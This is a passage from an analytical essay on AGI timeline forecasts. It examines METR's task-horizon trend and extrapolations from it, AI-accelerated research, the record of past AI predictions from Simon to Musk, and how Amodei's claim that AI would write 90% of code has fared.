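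Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, not 3.6, but this calculation combines measurements from two different sets of tasks. METR (2026) had already changed the set in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most, but not all, of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. As the best models began to pass nearly all the tasks, the estimates came to depend on the few they still failed and on details of the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the new set.

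Two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so choosing harder or easier tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks, where researchers more often have to guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike doesn't change the slope. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, but this remains untested.

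A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That might explain some fast progress in earlier years, but it can't explain the acceleration since March 2025, because the best models had already passed that range.

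### Extrapolating to a working month

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its length after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is today's horizon and d is the doubling time in months. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, a working month, as their target, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log2(167/27), or about 2.6 doublings.

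The starting point is lower for an 80% success rate. In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Dividing the 50% horizon of 27 hours by five gives an estimated 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon in November 2026 | Doublings needed | If d is 3.6 months | If d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 2.6 | 9 to 10 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
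| 80% | About 5.4 hours | 5.0 | 18 months (May 2028) | 35 months (October 2029) |

Requiring 80% therefore adds about eight months on the fast trend and 16 on the slow one. Todd reports that the 80% horizon on the older tasks reached three hours in April 2026. From that starting point, the fast trend gives January 2028, only a few months earlier than the date in the table.

The largest uncertainty about the starting point, a factor of 2.3 in the 27 hours, would move the date by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months on the fast trend. The doubling time matters more. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the central date for a 50% horizon of one month at mid-2029, but they noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring it forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

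The dates in the table cover much the same period as the industry leaders' predictions, which run from Musk's end of 2027 to Hassabis's late 2029. But the formula applies to software tasks, and Kwa and colleagues say that a one-month horizon on these is not the same as AGI. Predicting AGI from the formula also requires assuming that skill at long software tasks will carry over to most other cognitive work.

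### Schrittwieser's test of the method

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, predicted in September 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour working days by the middle of 2026. He was extrapolating from METR's trend. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which would have to double about 1.8 times to reach eight hours. At one doubling every seven months, that would have happened in late August 2026, slightly later than he predicted.

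The prediction of an eight-hour horizon by the end of June 2026 very probably came true for software tasks at 50% success. In February, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that it would complete tasks that take people that long about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, advised against taking the number literally because the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the bottom of that range is below eight. However, an employer would expect more than an even chance that a day's work gets done, and the prediction failed at 80% success. The 80% horizon was three hours in April, and even doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to only about five hours by the end of June.

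Simple extrapolation therefore passed this test, by the same standard the trend is based on. But the test covered less than two doublings, so it is weak evidence about whether extrapolation would hold over ten.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but the last step of the argument is that AI will shorten it. Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, and models are getting better at all of this. If each generation of models helps build the next one sooner, the doublings will come faster and faster.

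If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in 8.7 months, compared with 9.5 at a constant pace. Ten doublings, enough for tasks that would take a person about 14 working years, would take 23 months instead of 36. If each doubling instead took 10% *longer* than the last, ten would take 57 months. Predictions for 2027 therefore depend little on the feedback loop, but predictions of superintelligence soon afterwards depend heavily on it.

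The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI drives its own progress.)

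The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had expected a slower start. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. All of them now expect an AI researcher better than the best human ones in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge claims that AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters could also count the speed-up twice, because Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time comes from recent models and so already includes whatever help AI gave in building them. Only a further speed-up would shorten the doubling time.

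A further speed-up may be harder to get than the first. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half as slowly as before, research would go twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly, including the parts now spent waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips. METR found no bottleneck at a twofold speed-up, but there could still be one at tenfold.

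### Do checkable tasks flatter the models?

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, so developers have been training models on the kind of work that METR finds easiest to test. The tasks behind METR's chart are nearly all about software, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart with the suggestion, often stated outright, that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

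The evidence for this objection is good. Among tasks of the same length, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier ones, such as those set in a changing environment. METR later found that results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. For its November 2026 report it also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate test on real work at the research group Epoch AI, no model met the standard expected of employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

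Defenders of the trend reply that AI may be worse at messy work but still improve at it just as fast. Kwa and colleagues saw similar trends on messier and cleaner tasks, METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields from different starting points, and Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. If the horizon for real work is always k times shorter and doubles every d months, the delay is d × log2(k) months. Even a factor of 33 would mean a delay of only about 18 months on the fast trend, or three years on the slow one.

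That reply works only if the factor stays constant, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is growing. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

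These ratios exaggerate the gap between METR's measurements and real work, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from an index of benchmark scores; METR did not measure it. METR's own figure two months later was 27 hours at *50%* success, which suggests an 80% horizon of about five hours. That would make the gap about 27-fold. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam considers. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

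A 27-fold gap is still enormous, and METR's own results on judgment also support this objection, which has held up better through 2026 than any other. It is less certain whether the gap is growing, because Naam's comparison of growth rates covers only June to October.

### Half the time is not reliability

A 50% success rate is too low for work such as accounting. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple model where an agent has the same chance of failing in each unit of task length, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying each minute. Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. Under METR's curve, where the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, the 99% horizon would be even shorter, at about eight minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one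 would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

Unreliability matters less if someone notices the failures. If a program can check the result, the agent can try again, but this helps only on tasks where it sometimes succeeds. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could therefore never raise its success rate much above two-thirds, though a company that learnt which tasks it always completed could safely give it those.

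Results from 2026 have weakened the claim that reliability is not improving. The 80% horizon of three hours in April was longer than o3's 50% horizon had been a year earlier. On software tasks, models have reached a given horizon at 80% reliability roughly a year or less after reaching it at 50%. Nobody has measured the delay for 99% reliability, which many professions would require.

### Trends can end

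Any exponential trend in the real world eventually stops, and the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. Training compute cannot keep growing fourfold a year for long, since the cost of the largest projects grows too. The usual estimate is that money, power, chips or researchers will become a constraint around 2030, which would be too late to affect any of the dates in the table above.

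An earlier slowdown is possible if reinforcement learning runs out of easy gains. Doubling times fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, according to ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). In an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small share of their compute.

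Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found in November 2026. The predicted slowdown had not come by then, although the prediction has another year to run. Predictions in early 2025 that the trend was about to flatten were wrong. It will still flatten eventually, but no one has a good way to tell when.

### Is scaling enough?

Many AI researchers doubt a more basic premise of the argument, that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Sutskever and LeCun agree.

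Researchers have been too pessimistic about AI before. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems. These results should reduce confidence in researchers' judgment of what current methods cannot do. But others can check a proof, and reinforcement learning was always likely to work well in mathematics.

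The AAAI result is also a weaker objection to the industry's dates than it first appears, because the companies do not plan to rely on scale alone. They added reasoning and agent software to models that had mostly improved through size, and they can add something else if progress stalls. The doubters' best remaining evidence is the abilities that models still lack. Hassabis says AGI should keep learning from experience. METR's time horizons barely measure this, because each task is self-contained and an agent can finish each one without remembering the others.

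## How did earlier predictions of this kind turn out?

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, often because a new method had just done something impressive. Every such prediction with a deadline before 2020 failed. Some forecasts of narrower achievements were decades too early, others were much too late, and at least one was about right.

### From chess to any work at all

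Herbert Simon and Allen Newell helped write one of the first programs that could find proofs in logic. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about programs. Simon had delivered the paper on 14 November 1957, so the deadline was November 1967.

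The chess prediction came true almost 40 years later, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show how little evidence the two men had. They cited the logic program, a program that could distinguish the letter O from the letter A, a decent checkers program and a few rudimentary chess programs. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few", and nobody had yet measured how fast such programs were improving.

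In an email exchange about the chess prediction the year after Deep Blue's win, Simon called all four of his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He was right that computers would win at chess, but it took four times as long as he said.

He also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation* for this prediction, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 going by the date usually cited.

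Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This argument is only half convincing, because people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better. If a machine is ten times better than a person at accounts and twice as good at digging, it can still make sense for the machine to do the accounts and the person to dig. Simon's prediction about what machines could do had not come true by either deadline.

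### Did Minsky say "three to eight years"?

In November 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Sceptics still use the quotation, but according to Muehlhauser, Minsky vehemently denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called it "made up".

There are good reasons to believe Minsky. The article misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as almost ready to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Another researcher who had spent time with the reporter said many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. However, nobody seems to have found a copy of the rebuttal, and Minsky's recollection of having been more cautious dates from years later.

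A fair assessment should leave out the quotation and use what Minsky published himself. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the prediction failed.

The mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine could set off an "explosion" by designing better machines, and in 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 his guess for a machine far cleverer than any person was 1994, give or take ten years. His date had slipped by 16 years in eight years, about twice as fast as Musk's AGI dates have slipped since 2024.

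Not everyone in the field agreed with these men. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of the field's methods in 1965, which Muehlhauser found largely correct. Muehlhauser thinks that someone who had spent more than 40 hours studying the field at the time would probably have agreed more with Shannon than with Simon.

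### Moravec's computers arrived, but the minds did not

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second. Extrapolating from the measured fall in the cost of computing, he projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. People sometimes remember this hardware projection as a prediction of human-level AI by 2010.

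The supercomputer came early. Moravec (2004) noted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that Virginia Tech had just built a machine of that speed from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. But neither that machine nor any computer of 2010 had anything like a human mind. Moravec had extrapolated the cost of computing correctly, but he had no comparable data on how much intelligence a given amount of computing would produce.

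In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robot brains capable of 100 trillion operations a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He had already raised his estimate of the computing needed to that figure. He was more optimistic in 1974, when he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the necessary computing power in about ten years. Nobody made that effort, so it is fairer to call that forecast untested than wrong.

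### Should hospitals have stopped training radiologists?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In May 2025 Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

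A Swedish trial published in The Lancet supports the direction of his prediction. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only one radiologist read it, with a second reading for the highest-risk scans.

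In a trial, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial cannot show whether AI alone does better than radiologists.

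Reading images is also only part of the job, and took up 36% of radiologists' time in a study Mousa cites. If AI cut the time spent on all of that reading by 44%, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's working day, which growing demand for scans could easily absorb. Hinton's forecast about reading images was too early and may yet come true, but his advice was about the whole profession, and doctors who started training in 2016 qualified during a shortage of radiologists.

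### Musk's driverless cars

Musk's promises about driverless cars had much shorter deadlines, and he missed them repeatedly.

| Date of statement | Promise | Deadline | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About the end of 2017 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch | End of 2017 | No such drive |
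| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | None |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population, "probably" | End of 2025 | Small services in two areas, with Tesla staff in the cars |

Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis "next year for sure", a phrase he used again in 2025 about superintelligence. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in Austin, with a few cars and an employee in the passenger seat of each. In January 2026 it began carrying some passengers there with no employee on board.

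Like Musk, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was too optimistic. He said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, now called Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years late. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) used driverless cars as an example of a technology that had turned out much harder than many people expected. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists failed predictions of driverless cars from 1958 and 2016.

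Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some places. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By late October it operated in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Its cars had by then driven more than 300 million miles autonomously, according to *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026), which quotes the head of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company.

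Hubbard calculates that in the third quarter, Waymo's cars in California still stopped for help from remote staff about four times per 100 rides and drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter. In February, Waymo talked of expanding to more than 20 additional cities in 2026, but with two months left in the year, that looked unlikely.

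Driverless taxis arrived in the 2020s, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from Musk's missed predictions that they wouldn't. His record was much better evidence about Tesla's schedule than about the technology.

### Predictions that were too slow

After Deep Blue's victory, people who wanted a harder game for computers pointed to Go, which has far more possible positions than chess. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired that beating a top professional without a handicap might take ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, 19 years after Hut's prediction and less than two years after Coulom's.

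Coulom was wrong even though he knew as much about Go programs as almost anyone. AlphaGo combined the search methods he used with deep neural networks and was far stronger than earlier programs. An expert's knowledge of current methods is less useful for prediction when a new method is about to replace them.

A single set of forecasts can be too cautious about some milestones and too optimistic about others. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' forecasts of specific milestones with what happened. AI learned to write simple sorting algorithms in Python in 2021, five years earlier than forecast. It was also forecast to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, but still couldn't when the article appeared.

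Outsiders could also be too dismissive. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits he thought acquaintances who devoted their careers to AI were making a bad bet, and that the bet turned out better than he could have imagined. But they were betting that AI would become very important, not that it would do so by a particular date.

### Ninety-five predictions, counted

Famous cases are easy to cherry-pick. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) took a more systematic approach, using a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

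Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% probability. If someone had predicted only superintelligence or AI below human level, he used that date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. Each prediction was then labelled expert or non-expert.

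The most common predictions put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Experts disagreed by as much as 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala saw no difference between the experts' predictions and everyone else's, and concluded that experts had added nothing.

One explanation for why predictions cluster around 20 years ahead is that such a date is near enough to make the work seem important but too far off to embarrass the forecaster. This explanation can't account for today's industry leaders, who give dates only one to four years away and can expect to be around when those dates pass.

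The evidence was weaker for another popular explanation, the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of Wired proposed in 2007. It holds that people predict a welcome technology will arrive around the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the data with 65 predictions, shows almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they predicted AI would take (r = −0.017).

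The database is a poor sample of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people who had answered questions from a single interviewer. AI Impacts found that people who volunteer predictions in public give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date from people working on AGI was 2033, compared with 2051 from other AI researchers. The heads of AI companies volunteer their predictions and work on AGI, so they are likely to give early dates even if they are sincere.

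### Does past failure predict future failure?

Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the 15 predictions in their data that had already failed looked much like the others, with a similar spread in how many years ahead they looked. They inferred that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow.

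Short-range predictions fail first, so failed predictions should have shorter ranges on average than the rest, even if people's forecasting habits haven't changed. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2010, all three groups from 1980 have been proved wrong, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Ten-year predictions make up half of these failures but only a third of all the predictions. If failed predictions instead have about the same range as the rest, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

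Counting failures is also flawed because, until a technology arrives, every expired prediction of its arrival has been wrong. This was true of predictions of a computer chess champion until May 1997. The 15 failed predictions are also not independent, since they were all wrong for the same reason, which is that human-level AI had not arrived.

It makes more sense to count years. Suppose each year has the same unknown chance of bringing AGI, and every value of that chance is equally plausible at the start. After n years without AGI, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that it arrives within the next m years:

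P = m / (n + m + 1)

The field dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so n is 70 and the chance of AGI in the next three years is 3/74, or about 4%. The argument from history is useful mainly because it shows how much other evidence a forecaster needs. To raise the chance from 4% to 50%, the evidence of the last few years would have to be about 24 times as likely if AGI will arrive within three years as if it won't.

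Models that complete day-long software tasks are much better evidence than Simon had in 1957, but we would also see such models if AI mastered checkable work and then took decades to master the rest. How far someone moves from 4% depends mostly on how plausible they find that scenario.

A prediction can deserve more weight when it is based on a measured trend. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the improving performance of chess programs and predicted that one would beat the best human players by 2000. He was right, whereas Simon and Newell had predicted the same milestone 30 years too early. This is only one success, and people remember it because it succeeded, but Kurzweil had data on the ability he was predicting, while Moravec extrapolated the cost of computing to predict intelligence. Using METR's time horizons to predict AI's performance on software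 tasks resembles Kurzweil's method, but using them to predict AGI resembles Moravec's.

A near deadline is a weaker reason for confidence. It leaves less time for surprises, but *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found almost no relationship between how far ahead forecasters were looking, from six months to more than six years, and how well they did. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata found that predictions about 2025 made from 2023 to 2025 had mostly overestimated progress, although people who expect dramatic change are also more likely to publish predictions. Musk's robotaxi promise also had a deadline less than two years away.

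Near deadlines are useful mainly because they soon give each forecaster a track record. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, found that futurists who predicted badly had rarely studied their past errors seriously. A forecaster's own misses are better evidence about them than other people's are. Musk's late robotaxis are a good reason to doubt his dates for AGI, but we can infer very little about Legg's dates from Simon's mistake about chess.

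## Did AI come to write 90% of code when predicted?

Amodei's prediction about code is the easiest recent one to check, because it included a number and a deadline only months away. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen in time, except perhaps on the most generous reading of what he said. At Anthropic the prediction seems to have come true up to a year or so late, and by mid-2026 it may have come true for the world's code as well. But a programmer whose AI writes 90% of the lines isn't ten times as productive, and researchers have struggled to measure how much faster programmers have become.

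### What Amodei said

Amodei was answering a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. He said programming was one of the areas where AI was progressing fastest, and that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months". He was less sure about the following months, saying that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026.

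People who quote the prediction often leave out the rest of Amodei's answer, which appears in CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said a programmer would still have to specify what the app should do, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to other people's code and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they had such work to do. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too but gave no date, so the fact that programmers still had jobs in September 2025 is not evidence against his prediction.

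Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, and the grade his prediction gets depends heavily on which code counts. jessicata graded it "False in the relevant sense" and argued that the number of lines is not a relevant measure, since anyone can write a script that generates lines. One reader replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of how much code there is, and guessed that Amodei had meant economically useful code.

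### All the world's code

The first reading, that AI would write 90% of all code everywhere, is the most literal and the hardest to check. Some time after the six months had passed, The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude how the prediction had fared. Claude gave it an F and, citing industry surveys, estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share of all code would have to be more than double Claude's estimate for the prediction to be right.

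Programmers' accounts from that autumn also suggest that the prediction did not come true. In interviews carried by Michigan Public (2025), many but not all software engineers said they had seen no lasting gain in efficiency from AI. Some described untangling AI-generated code that colleagues had handed them.

In February 2026, METR (2026) put the share of GitHub commits that came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about 4%. GitHub hosts much of the world's software, and a commit is a saved batch of changes. The figure covers only one company's tool, so it is a minimum for AI as a whole.

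In 2025, the technology blog Daring Fireball saved the prediction in its calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. Its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) instead conceded that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines of code, and probably more. This was an informed guess that did not rest on a count of code.

GitHub's total commits allow a better guess. The site received roughly one billion commits in 2025, or about 19 million a week, and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Suppose the two figures count the same thing and AI made every commit that people didn't. AI's share would then exceed 90% if people made fewer than 27.5 million commits a week, which is 43% more than the whole site's weekly average in 2025. That makes 90% plausible by mid-2026, about nine months late. However, ordinary automated programs also make commits,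 and agents may commit smaller changes than people do, so AI's share of lines could be quite different.

### Large software firms

A narrower reading counts only code that engineers at large software companies merge into the shared codebase. jessicata thought this was much closer to what the prediction should mean, and expected that AI's share of this code had been below 90% in September 2025. Claude's estimate of 20% to 25% for production code is also below 90%, though it wasn't limited to large firms.

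AI's share of code probably varied a lot with the type of work. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI, told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, which is the code for the part of a website or app that users interact with. A reader of jessicata's list expected AI's share to be highest at companies doing routine work with many small variations on established patterns.

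Amodei said in October 2025 that the prediction had come true at "a number of companies that we work with", but he didn't name them. Large firms in general had not reached 90% by the deadline, and it remains unsettled whether they have since.

### Anthropic's own code

Anthropic has good data on its code and strong reasons to use its own product. Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. If Amodei meant his own company, he was predicting a rise from a few percent to 90% in about half a year.

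In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, and Amodei said this was true on many teams but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first answer. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, told NPR the same month that Claude Code wrote most of the code, but declined to give a percentage.

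Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, and that the company-wide average was more like 50%. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included any code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once and thrown away. On that count, the prediction might have come true roughly on time.

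Greenblatt took Amodei's wording to imply about a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months. He thought his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit", which means he would have given a miss slightly more than twice the 35% probability that Amodei's wording implied. That is a modest difference between forecasters. Greenblatt was more troubled that Amodei had called the prediction true without clearly correcting himself. He worried that Anthropic would be just as slow to admit a mistake about powerful AI.

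In January 2026 Cherny announced that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. He probably relied on AI far more than the typical engineer, since his job is to build the tool.

According to Anthropic's June report, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic called this figure conservative because its system for attributing code has gaps and because older automatic tools, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. For example, if Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines and those tools generated 11, Claude would have written about 90% of the 89 lines that the tools didn't generate. The company's leaders had put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code.

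LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (27 October 2026), an article about the prospectus Anthropic filed before going public, put the share of Claude's code written by Claude at 90%. If that refers to merged code, as the 80% figure did, Anthropic reached the threshold between May and October 2026, 8 to 13 months late. In October 2025, Greenblatt had guessed that it would take 9 to 15 months from the original prediction, or until June 2026 at the latest. That guess was close, and could prove exactly right if automatically generated lines are excluded.

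| Reading | About September 2025 | About March 2026 | Latest figure in 2026 | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | About 40%, Claude's estimate from surveys | At least 4% of GitHub commits, from Claude Code alone | Plausibly over 90% of commits by mid-year, inferred from GitHub's growth | Perhaps nine months |
| Merged code at large software firms | Perhaps 20% to 25%, Claude's estimate for all production code | No count across firms | No count across firms | Unsettled |
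| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October, Greenblatt's estimate | Probably between 50% and 80%, judging by the counts before and after | Over 80% in May, Anthropic's count; 90% in October, LeMagIT | Probably 8 to 13 months |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Closer to 90% than 50% in October, Greenblatt's estimate | 100% for Cherny himself in January | 90% or more, its leaders' estimate | Possibly on time |

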